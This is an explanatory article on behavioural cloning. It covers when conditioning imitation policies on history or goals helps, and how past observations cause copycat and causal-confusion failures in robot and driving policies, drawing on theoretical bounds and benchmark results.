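# When conditioning an imitation policy on its history or its goal helps, and when past observations mislead it

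## What is behavioural cloning, and how does it fail?

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to teach a machine a skill by example. A computer records what a person sees and does while performing a task. A model then learns to predict the person's actions from what they saw. Behavioural cloning is one form of imitation learning, the wider field of learning from demonstrations. Engineers use it for cars, robot arms and game-playing programs, and training a language model to predict the next word of human text is formally the same method.

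Suppose a person drives a car with a camera behind the windscreen for some hours, and ten times a second a computer stores the camera image and the steering wheel angle. The person is called the *expert*, however well they drive. The image is the *observation*. It shows only part of the *state*, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the speed of every nearby vehicle and the grip of the road. A *policy* is a function from the observation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A *rollout* is a run in which the trained policy controls the car, so its own steering determines what the camera films next.

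The idea is old. In University of Washington's *Imitation Learning*, a lecture for robotics students, the original example is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle along roads in 1989. The training objective is short enough to write out. Over all recorded pairs of an observation oᵢ and an action aᵢ, choose the policy π that maximises

Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Here π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the policy assigns to what the driver did. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted steering angle, maximising this sum amounts to minimising the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles, which is a common loss in driving research. The objective does not account for the consequences of an action, and shuffling the pairs from all the drives would not change the sum.

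### Why a low test error can go with bad driving

The usual check on a supervised model is its *held-out error*, the prediction error on demonstrations kept back from training. This is a fair test of a photo classifier, whose answers don't affect which photos come next, but a driving policy's steering does affect which images it receives next. Suppose the policy steers slightly too far left and the car drifts half a metre towards the verge. A competent driver seldom goes there, so the recordings contain few images from that position, and the policy's output is a guess. A poor guess takes the car further out, where the images are even less like those in training. This gap between the inputs in training and the inputs in the policy's own rollouts is called *distribution shift*.

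*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows this failure clearly in a racing game. The policy imitated a human player's steering on a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off anywhere. More laps of demonstration did not reduce the falls. The laps were nearly all alike and did little to show how to get back from the edge. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position the demonstrations did not cover.

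*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) reports only a weak correlation between the held-out prediction error of a varied set of networks and how well they drove in a simulator. Two networks with identical error could drive very differently, and one with very low error could drive catastrophically. This is partly because average error ignores when the errors occur. A car wobbles in its lane if its steering errors scatter left and right from one frame to the next, but it hits the kerb if errors of the same size all point left.

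Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison over more towns and more kinds of traffic offence, and found an even weaker correlation. Distribution shift is only one of the reasons they give. Another is that almost all recorded driving is uneventful, so the moments that matter barely affect the average error. Squared error also penalises a swerve into an empty lane as much as a swerve into an occupied one. Good scores and bad driving are therefore not enough on their own to prove distribution shift, because the score may have measured the wrong thing.

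### The worst-case bounds

Theory gives a sense of how large the damage from distribution shift can be. Let a task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that *the expert* visits. Write J(π) for the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) for the expert's. The classical result, which Ross and Bagnell proved and Ross and colleagues restate, is

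J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10, while the worst possible run has a cost of 100.

An example shows where the square comes from. A policy whose error rate averages 0.001 over 100 steps could have a 0.1 probability of error at the first step and no chance of error at later steps on the expert's path. One run in ten would then leave that path immediately. If the policy never finds its way back, each of those runs accumulates the full loss of 100, so the expected loss is 10. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can go wrong, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can affect.

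Suppose instead that the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states that *it* visits. Then the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, so the bound is Tε. In the example, this bound is 0.1, a hundred times smaller than before.

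The comparison makes the second bound look slightly better than it is, because the two epsilons are different quantities. A policy with an error of 0.001 on the recordings may have a far higher error on the states it reaches itself, and reducing that error takes work. Also, if one mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. T²ε is only an upper bound, so it may be far from the actual cost. At ten decisions a second, 100 steps is ten seconds of driving. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps, so with an error of 0.001, T²ε is 36,000, six times the highest possible cost.

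Where a real task falls depends a good deal on what the demonstrations cover. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, showed that if the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, plain cloning does worse than the expert by at most TCuε. With C = 5 and u = 1, this bound is 0.5 in the running example. Disturbing the expert on purpose therefore helps, because the recordings then contain recoveries. Codevilla and colleagues injected noise into the expert's driving in 10% of their training data for this reason.

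### DAgger: labels from where the policy goes

Ross and colleagues proposed the following procedure, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), to achieve the second bound instead of the first.

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings, as in ordinary cloning.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each of them with the action they would have taken.
4. Add these new pairs to all the earlier data.
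5. Retrain on the whole collection and return to step 2. After the last round, keep whichever policy did best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert may also control some randomly chosen steps, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

In the racing game, with one lap of new data per round, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. Mario learned to get unstuck because the training data now included situations where he was stuck. The drawback of DAgger is that an expert has to label the new data. Mario's expert was a program, so it could label as much as needed. A human has to say how they would have steered a car that is not responding to them, which is hard to do well at speed. DAgger also cannot supply information that the observation lacks. If the right action depends on something outside the image, the error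 on the policy's own states cannot fall below some minimum, which remains in the bound as ε.

### What changed in 2024

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the gap between learning from recordings alone and learning with an expert on call is smaller than the difference between T² and T suggests. That difference had commonly been taken to mean that learning from recordings alone is fundamentally worse. The paper bounds the probability that the policy and the expert disagree *anywhere* in a run, which is a different quantity from the one in the T²ε inequality, and that inequality still holds. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so the probability is the same whichever of them is in control, and recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it.

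Maximising the log-probability objective over n demonstrated runs pushes this probability down in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting shortfall in reward is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. If only success at the end counts, R is a constant and the length of the task drops out. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the growth is linear, which earlier theory had promised only for methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same assumptions, no method with access to the expert can do better across the board.

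This result depends heavily on three assumptions. The expert must be deterministic; if it acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², and in the worst case expert correction does not help. The policy must use the same parameters at every time step, which is normal practice. The model must also be able to represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues guaranteed this in their tests on a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider by giving the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, and performance did not worsen as episodes got longer.

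Human drivers easily violate the assumption that the policy class contains the expert's policy. A driver who checked the mirror two seconds ago acts on knowledge that the current image does not contain, so no function of that image can reproduce the driver's actions. This is called misspecification. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) separates it from errors due to scarce data or imperfect optimisation, since neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it. When misspecification is measured as the rate of disagreement with the expert, the old dependence on T returns in Foster and colleagues' bounds.

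In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts with access to the full state of a simulated body, then cloned them into policies that received only the last three camera frames. As episodes lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, the cloned policies fell further behind the experts, and policies trained with DAgger did so to a lesser extent. They suggest that the widening gap comes more from misspecification than from scarce data. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on a comparison with Foster and colleagues' work, which used a rather different set-up.

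Steering adds another problem because it is continuous. The 2024 guarantee requires a policy to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time, which is feasible for button presses but not for angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone has an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though disturbances in the underlying system die out by themselves. These are worst cases; the simulated walker also has continuous actions, and its error did not grow that way. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and in the paper's simulations, so did policies that commit to several actions at a time.

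### Adding the past, or a goal

If a policy fails because the expert used information the policy never receives, the obvious response is to give it more information, such as past observations. A history-conditioned policy has the form π(aₜ | oₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, oₜ), where the *context length* k is the number of time steps of observations it receives. There are three common ways to feed these observations to the policy.

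The simplest way to give a policy some history is to use *stacked frames*, which means joining the last few observations into one large input and training as before. Two images of the car ahead, taken a tenth of a second apart, show whether it is getting closer. Early Atari-playing programs used the last four screens. However, the policy loses anything older than the window. Song and colleagues note that some tasks need a long memory, and that large stacks of images can make complex behaviour harder to learn.

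A *recurrent network* keeps a running summary of what it has observed. At each step it combines the previous summary with the new observation, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), and computes the action from hₜ. The summary can in principle hold information from the start of the drive, but its size is fixed, and the network has to learn during training what to keep.

*Attention over a window* stores the past steps separately. For each decision, the network scores every stored step for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the steps' contents. A glance in the mirror four seconds ago can then influence the decision more than the last twenty frames do, but a longer window requires more computation. Any of these methods can use past actions as well as past observations. The inputs to the 2010 Mario controller already included the last four images and the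 last six actions.

The other input we could add is a *goal*. At a crossroads, the same image may precede a left turn in one recording and a right turn in another, so a policy that sees only the image cannot determine which turn to make, however much data it is trained on. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | o, g), receives a description g of the desired outcome along with the observation o. In the driving networks of Codevilla and colleagues, g was one of four commands (continue, straight, left, right), recorded with every image and steering angle. The goal can also be a picture of the destination or a written instruction. If it wasn't recorded, we can fill it in afterwards from where the recording ended.

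Conditioning a policy on its history or its goal widens the range of experts it can represent. It also lets the policy learn more patterns from the recordings, including some that hold only while the expert is in control. For instance, a policy with access to its recent past may learn to repeat its last action. We therefore need to find out which failures of cloning each addition can repair and which it can cause.

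## Why is the current observation often not enough to copy a person?

A policy that receives only the current observation can copy an expert exactly if the expert's choice depends on nothing else. This condition is the *Markov assumption*. For every history of observations o₁, …, oₜ, it requires

π*(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) = π*(aₜ | oₜ)

where π* is the expert's policy. A separate Markov assumption concerns the environment: the next state depends only on the current state and action. One can hold without the other. A drawer slides the same way whatever happened a minute ago, but the person opening it may have just looked in the drawer above.

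The assumption about the expert fails if two histories end in the same observation and the expert acts differently after each. *Chronos* (2026), a paper on long robot tasks, states the problem this way. The training data then contain two different actions for the same observation. Suppose that when a certain image appears, the expert waits 80% of the time and pulls a handle the other 20%. With enough data, the log-probability objective produces a policy that waits with probability 0.8 each time it sees the image, whatever came before. Under squared error, the policy outputs the average of the two actions, which is a pull at a fifth of the usual speed, something the expert never did.

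### What people use besides the present view

Sometimes the observation omits part of the state, such as the speed of the car ahead or the position of an object behind the robot's arm. The person saw the object a moment earlier and remembers where it was. If we recorded the full state, the person might satisfy the Markov assumption, meaning that their actions depend only on the current state. A speed sensor or a second camera could then fix the problem without giving the policy any memory.

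People also have intentions and styles that cameras don't record. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, give speed, curvature and strategy as examples of style that carry over from earlier actions to later ones. A driver who has braked gently all morning will probably brake gently at the next junction, even though a driver who brakes hard would see the same junction. The past is only partial evidence, since a driver who plans to turn left two streets ahead may not have done anything yet that shows it. If we know the intention, we can give it to the policy as a goal.

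Other tasks require a person to count, or to remember which stage they have reached. Soup looks the same before and after it is salted, so a cook has to remember whether they have added the salt. Torne and colleagues built a simulated counting task in which a robot must put a square nut on a peg and take it off twice before leaving it on. *Mem4Act* (2026) tests memory on RoboMME, a set of robot tasks that includes counting and keeping track of hidden objects.

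Finally, people pause, hesitate and react late. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) examined demonstrations in which a person steers a simulated arm to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The hand reaches the handle, stops for several steps, perhaps so the person can check the grip, and then pulls. Almost nothing in the image changes during the pause, so a memoryless policy can learn only a fixed chance of moving at each step, not how many steps to wait. On a held-out demonstration, its prediction error was similar to that of a policy using an older observation, except around step 80, during the pause. In rollouts, the memoryless policy left the demonstrated path at the same point.

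Reaction time causes a related mismatch. A driver's foot moves a fraction of a second after the light turns green, so the recording pairs the first few images of the green light with no acceleration. The driver was responding to an earlier image than the one recorded with the action.

### Several acceptable actions are a different problem

Behaviour is *multimodal* if the expert might take any of several distinct actions in the same state. For example, someone walking towards a tree can pass it on the left or on the right. If they decide by tossing a coin when they reach the tree, their earlier steps don't help predict which side they take, and the Markov assumption holds. The policy needs an output distribution that can have two peaks, because the average of left and right leads into the tree.

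Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, tested how much this kind of output matters. Their recurrent policies normally predicted a mixture of several bell curves over actions. When the policies predicted a single action instead, their success rate on a two-armed task with demonstrations from six people fell by 58% of its original value. The policies' memory did not make up for the simpler output.

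The two problems look alike in a dataset of single observations, because in both the same image can precede different actions. We can tell them apart by looking at the history. If an expert always waits exactly five steps before moving, we can predict from the history exactly when they will move, but the history doesn't help if they decide by tossing a coin.

Many demonstrations are both multimodal and dependent on the past. A person picks one of two objects more or less at random and then sticks with the choice, which requires remembering it unless the hand's position already shows which object it was. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how a policy with only two frames of context fails to stick with a choice. In a simulated kitchen, the robot approached a light switch, then swerved towards a knob and collided.

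### What a memoryless policy can still match

If an expert uses memory, it does not follow that a memoryless policy must earn less reward. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that under fairly mild conditions some Markov policy visits the same states and takes the same actions in them, equally often on average. The quantity that stays the same is the *occupancy measure*, the expected number of times in a run that the policy takes action a in state s:

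μ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later visits less weight; with γ = 1, all visits count equally. Let μ(s) be the sum of μ(s, a) over all actions. With finitely many states and actions, the matching Markov policy is

π̃(a | s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s)

In each state, π̃ takes each action with the same probability as the expert, averaged over all the histories that lead to that state.

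To see why this works, we can count arrivals. A run either starts in a state s′ or gets there from some earlier state, so

μ(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

where p₀ gives the starting probabilities and P the probability of each next state. This holds for policies with memory too, because P depends only on the current state and action. By construction μ(s, a) = μ(s) π̃(a | s), and substituting this into the sum gives the equation that the occupancy of π̃ itself must satisfy. Laroche and colleagues then apply the equation to itself over and over, and show that the leftover term shrinks to zero, so the two occupancies are equal. Expected total reward is Σ r(s, a) μ(s, a), where r(s, a) is the average reward for taking a in s, so that is equal as well.

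The theorem applies only when the policy observes the full state. Suppose an expert watches someone hide a ball at random under one of two identical cups. The ball's position is part of the state, but a policy that sees only the cups afterwards can't observe it, so it picks the right cup half the time at best.

There is also a technical condition, that the occupancy is *σ-finite*. This means that we can divide the states into a countable number of groups, each with a finite expected number of visits. It always holds if γ is below 1, or if runs end after a finite number of steps on average. Laroche and colleagues give two examples of what goes wrong otherwise, both with a single state, two actions and no discounting:

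- One action ends the run and the other continues it. The expert tosses a coin at the first step, then either ends the run or continues forever. On average they take the ending action half a time per run. A Markov policy with any chance of ending will end sooner or later, so it takes that action once per run, and a policy with no chance of ending never takes it. No Markov policy averages one half.
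- Neither action ends the run, and the expert alternates between them in stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. The proportion of each action never settles, so the ratio that defines π̃ has no value.

The third exception is an expert whose memory carries over from one run to the next, for instance because they improve with practice. Such a person has no single occupancy measure. But we can treat each recorded run as coming from a separate policy and pick one of these policies at random at the start of a run. The theorem covers this mixture, so one Markov policy can match the pooled visits, even in a dataset from several people.

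### A cook who stirs three times

Two policies can have the same occupancy but produce very different runs. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. Suppose the expert is a cook who always stirs a pot three times and then leaves, and the pot looks the same after every stir. Each run contains four decisions at the pot, three to stir and one to leave. With γ = 1, the Markov policy with the same occupancy stirs with probability 3/4 and leaves with probability 1/4. Behavioural cloning finds the same policy, because these probabilities maximise the log-probability of the recordings.

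The average number of stirs is (3/4) / (1/4) = 3, the same as the cook's. The probability of exactly k stirs is (3/4)ᵏ × 1/4, which gives the following distribution.

| Stirs before leaving | Cook | Memoryless clone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 4 or more | 0% | 31.6% |

The clone stirs exactly three times in only 27 of 256 runs, and its most common behaviour is to leave without stirring. If every stir improves the soup by the same amount, the clone does as well on average as the person it copies. If the recipe works only with exactly three stirs, the success rate drops from 100% for the person to 10.5% for the clone. This is consistent with the theorem, because a reward that depends on the number of stirs makes that number part of the state, and the clone doesn't observe it.

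Removing the randomness makes things worse. A policy that always takes its most probable action will stir forever.

Adding one or two past observations helps only a little. With two observations in total, the clone can tell when it has just arrived, because the earlier image doesn't show the pot yet, so it always stirs at least once. After that it leaves with probability 1/3 at each decision, and it stirs exactly three times in (2/3)² × 1/3, or 14.8%, of runs. Three observations raise this to 25%. Four observations solve the problem, because the window reaches back to before the first stir.

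A clock would also work if the cook always starts at the same time. Lazzati and colleagues point out that in a fully observed problem, a Markov policy that receives the step number can match the expert's distribution of states at every time step. Without the step number, which most robot policies do not receive, only the totals over the run are sure to match.

### Recurrent networks on human demonstrations

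Mandlekar and colleagues made an influential early comparison of cloning with and without memory on human data, and their tasks and datasets became the robomimic benchmark. In five simulated tasks, a robot lifts a cube, moves a can, fits a square nut on a rod, passes a hammer between two arms, or assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. The demonstrations came from three sources.

- One experienced person, controlling the robot remotely, gave 200 demonstrations of each task.
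- Six people of mixed skill gave 50 each for every task except the tool hanging.
- For the two easiest tasks, a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, produced demonstrations. The researchers saved copies of it throughout its training and recorded 300 runs from each.

They trained an ordinary network on single observations and a recurrent network on sequences. The networks received the exact positions of the objects in one version of the experiment and camera images in the other. The percentages below are success rates averaged over three training runs. For each run, they used the best result that any saved version of the network achieved in 50 attempts, which inflates the success rates of both methods.

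| Demonstrator and task | Positions, no memory | Positions, recurrent | Images, no memory | Images, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, cube | 65.3 | 70.7 | – | – |
| Program, can | 64.7 | 68.7 | – | – |
| One person, cube | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| One person, can | 95.3 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| One person, nut | 78.7 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| One person, hammer | 17.3 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 72.0 |
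| One person, tool | 29.3 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 67.3 |
| Six people, cube | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Six people, can | 86.0 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 96.0 |
| Six people, nut | 52.7 | 78.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Six people, hammer | 11.3 | 65.3 | 18.7 | 42.0 |

Memory helped most in the hammer task, which is long and has several stages. It also tended to help more when the data came from six people, as we would expect if the policy has to infer from the first few movements whose style it is copying. Hesitation in the demonstrations may matter too. Mandlekar and colleagues split the six people into three pairs by skill and trained on each pair's demonstrations separately. In the nut task, the recurrent network outperformed the ordinary one by 17 points when trained on the least skilled pair's demonstrations and by 7 points when trained on the most skilled pair's. The less skilled people took longer over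 their demonstrations, though nobody measured how much of that time they spent pausing.

The tool task is the exception. With the same demonstrations, the recurrent network did ten points worse when given exact positions and 47 points better when given images, so the size of the gain depends on more than who gave the demonstrations. The gain is not always larger with images. On the hammer task, when one person demonstrated, it was 54 points with positions and 17 with images. Images may hide more of the state that memory can restore, but that cannot be the whole explanation.

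The benchmark is also weak evidence that memory helps more with human data than with machine data. The program's demonstrations cover only the cube and the can, and human data gave 100% on the cube with or without memory, so only the can allows a comparison. There, with exact positions, memory added 4.0 points for the program's data, 4.7 for one person's and 14.0 for six people's. The program's data also mix copies of the program from many stages of its training. Even if each copy acted on the current state alone, the mixture would violate the Markov assumption, because the first few actions reveal how skilled the copy is.

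### Changing only the expert

Zeng and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2026. They wrote a program that picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top in simulation. The program used only the current and previous states, and the policies that copied it received two frames, so the Markov assumption held for those inputs. They then made the program act more like a person by adding a hidden plan that shifted its waypoints in each run, waits of up to 16 steps between stages, and a varying number of attempts to line up the leg. They kept the network, training and task the same.

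Policies that copied the plain program did best when they chose a new action at every step. Policies that copied the version with human habits, or a real person, did poorly that way and better when they committed to several actions before taking a new observation. Often the robot hovered over the leg and repeatedly lined it up without picking it up, much like the clone that never stops stirring. A policy can't tell from two frames how long a pause has lasted or how many attempts came before.

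More expert corrections did not solve this. Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds of a variant of DAgger, adding 40 corrections each time. This reduced simple failures such as missed insertions, but the repeated alignments continued because the corrections depended on the past just as the original demonstrations had. But these results come from 200 or more demonstrations. With only 100, even the policy copying the plain program did better when it committed to four actions at a time, so scarce data can produce the same symptom.

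### A measurement from 2026

Lazzati and colleagues tested human demonstrations from Libero-90, a collection of 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 demonstrations each. They trained a network to predict the next 20 actions from one observation, which let them compare how well it predicted the same recorded action from the current observation and from older ones. Averaged over the tasks, the held-out error was lowest when the observation was ten steps old, and every delay of less than 18 steps gave a lower error than no delay.

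This should not happen if the expert acts only on the current observation. An older observation could then be related to the action only through the current one, so it could not contain more information about the action than the current one does. The result is therefore good evidence that these people's actions depended on the past in some way.

This result doesn't identify the cause, since pauses, slow reactions and images that omit part of the state could all contribute. A trained network's error is also only an indirect measure of the information in an observation, because the network may use one input less well than another.

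The size of the effect on a task poorly predicted how much a policy's performance dropped from lacking memory. Lazzati and colleagues compared the advantage of the best delay on each task with the improvement from executing ten predicted actions at a time, and found little correlation. On several tasks, the current observation predicted the person's actions about as well as an older one did, yet the policy that chose a new action at every step still succeeded much less often than the one that executed ten at a time.

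## What is the evidence that past observations can make a policy worse?

Suppose a driver waits at a red light, then releases the brake and presses the throttle when the light turns green. A recording of this contains 100 consecutive decisions, each either brake or throttle, and the driver switches once. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets 99 of the 100 decisions right. In a rollout, however, the previous action is the policy's own. The car starts with the brake on, so the policy keeps braking however long the light stays green.

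*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses a traffic light in this way to explain why a policy with access to the past can score better but drive worse. Held-out recordings don't expose the fault, because they too consist almost entirely of repeated actions. A policy that ignores the past and looks at the light, but misjudges three images in 100, has three times the error rate of the copying policy, yet it sets off within a step or two of the light changing.

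The copying policy would eventually start moving if it sampled its actions from the predicted probabilities. If the light changes halfway through the recording, about one in 50 brake decisions is followed by a throttle. The policy would then set off with a probability of about 2% at each step, whether the light is red or green.

A policy that reads the light perfectly gets all 100 decisions right, so copying is not the best solution even by the standard of the training objective. But only one decision in 100 gives the network any reason to learn what a green light looks like, and a network that already copies has little error left to remove. In a follow-up, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turned this into a rough inequality. Let a *changepoint* be a decision that past actions don't predict, and count each such failure as an error of 1. Training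 then prefers copying if

error of the best-driving policy on the recordings > proportion of changepoints

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.01. The best-driving policy's error can easily exceed that if the images are hard to interpret or the expert is inconsistent. The paper acknowledges that the argument is incomplete, because a third policy might drive better than the copying policy and also have a lower error.

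The 2020 paper proposes that copying arises when two conditions hold:

1. The expert's actions correlate strongly over time.
2. The policy can easily recover past actions from the observations it receives.

People steer and brake smoothly, so ordinary driving meets the first condition. Recording more often strengthens it. At twice the rate, copying the previous action would be right 199 times out of 200 at the same traffic light. The second condition can hold even if the policy doesn't receive its past actions, because two successive images show whether the car moved, which a single image usually doesn't.

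*Copycat behaviour*, *latching* and *inertia* all mean roughly that the policy repeats or extrapolates past actions instead of responding to the current observation. Driving researchers mostly use "inertia" for a car that has stopped and does not start moving again.

### Reports from driving

The concern dates back at least to *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, in which LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a network to steer a 50 cm truck around obstacles. The training data were recordings from the winter of 2003–04 of a person driving the truck by remote control. The network received one pair of images from two cameras and had no memory. Several images in a row would have made nearby obstacles easier to pick out, but the researchers decided against them because successive images also reveal the truck's current rate of turn. Steering changes slowly, so the rate of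 turn is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle. The researchers argued that a network trained on such images would continue whatever turn it was making, and the truck would drive in circles.

LeCun and colleagues gave a good reason for leaving history out, but they did not report any runs that included it. Their paper is therefore better described as a prediction that history hurts performance, although later papers often list it as an early report of this effect.

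The same worry shaped a much larger system at Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network trained on 30 million examples of real driving, about 60 days' worth. The network's inputs were drawings of the scene from above, one of which showed the car's past positions as a trail of dots. In the training data, an expert driver made that trail, and the dots usually get closer together before a stop sign because the driver has already begun to slow down. The network may therefore learn to stop only when it sees that the car is slowing down. In a rollout, no expert slows the car first, so the network would drive past the sign. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues erased the trail from half of the training examples, leaving only the current position. The stop sign is an example of what such a network could learn, and they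 did not present it as a measured failure.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) measured such a harm in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their policies drove in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and imitated a program that knew the exact positions of all the other vehicles and pedestrians. The input was a single image, the car's current speed and a command such as "take the next right". Without the speed, the network could not learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. But speed also depends on earlier throttle and braking, so it carries information about the past even when the input has only one image. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays stationary at the next step. The network can therefore learn to associate low speed with not accelerating, and the car may never start again after stopping for a red light.

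The researchers measured the proportion of runs that failed because the car stood still, with no throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. This proportion rose with the amount of training data. They trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and 10 hours gave the best results in most of their tests. Copying the last action explains the rise better than a shortage of data does, since the extra hours are mostly routine driving, in which repeating that action works.

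However, the count only shows that the car stood still, which might also happen because the network failed to recognise a green light. Chance also affects how a network fails. Of two networks that differed only in the random seed used in training, one was more prone to rear-end collisions, while the other often stopped when nothing was in its way. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points to another way an added input such as speed can do harm. Each extra variable spreads the same recordings over more combinations of values, so even a policy that did not copy at all would be more likely to get into a combination that the data barely cover.

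### A better score and more collisions

The clearest early comparison of driving with and without history is in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which used the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Wang, Devin and colleagues recorded 2.5 million images of the game's own navigation system driving along 1,000 random routes. Their network received the view from the front of the car and a map-like drawing of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which another network inferred from the same view. It chose between nine actions, each combining a direction (left, straight or right) with a speed (fast, slow or stop). In one version, the drawing also showed where the car had been.

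They tested the networks at eight locations absent from the training data, with ten runs of about ten minutes at each. If the car got stuck or stopped for 30 seconds, the game took over, which counted as an intervention. The drawing either turned with the car or kept north at the top.

| Drawing | Past positions | Held-out perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
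|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Turns with car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North at top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North at top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts the expert's recorded actions, so lower is better. Perplexity in the usual sense cannot fall below 1, so these figures are presumably its logarithm, the average of −log π(a | o). With natural logarithms, 0.834 means that the network with history gave the expert's choice a probability of about 43% on (geometric) average, compared with 37% for the network without it. History improved the predictions, but it also cut the distance between interventions by 46% with one kind of drawing and by 59% with the other, and collisions roughly doubled or rose even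 more.

The paper gives no unit for the distance, and metres don't fit, because one intervention every 268.95 m would be about 0.37 per 100 m, but the table lists 1.30. The two columns may average the runs differently, so the distances are safest to compare only with each other. The spread in the collision figures is also large, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but the direction is the same for both drawings and all three driving measures.

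In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also tried adding a road map to the drawing instead of past positions. The distances fell to 218.94 and 213.79, and the perplexity got slightly worse, so an extra input can do some harm without any copying. Only the past positions improved the prediction while making the driving much worse.

They attribute the result to overfitting to the expert's data. But the network with history also did better on held-out driving, so this can't be overfitting in the usual sense, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones from the same source. Copying fits the numbers well, since the spacing and curve of the past positions reveal the car's recent speed and steering. However, nobody checked whether the network's actions followed its own previous ones, so the evidence for copying is indirect.

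### Showing the policy its previous action

Real history contains both useful information and a record of past actions, so when adding it makes a policy worse, it is hard to tell why. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) isolated the effect of past actions by adding only the previous action to the policy's input.

They introduce the idea with an imaginary car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and an identical network receives the same image with the dashboard covered. In the recordings, the light is on in nearly every image where the driver is braking, so the first network can predict braking from the light alone. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking. The second network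 has to use what it can see through the windscreen, such as a pedestrian. The example is only an illustration, and nobody trained these two networks.

The light is a *nuisance variable*, an input that correlates with the expert's action in the data but does not influence it. De Haan and colleagues call a policy's reliance on such a variable *causal misidentification*. Copycat behaviour is causal misidentification in which the nuisance variable is a past action. They formalise the problem with causal graphs, diagrams that show which variables influence which.

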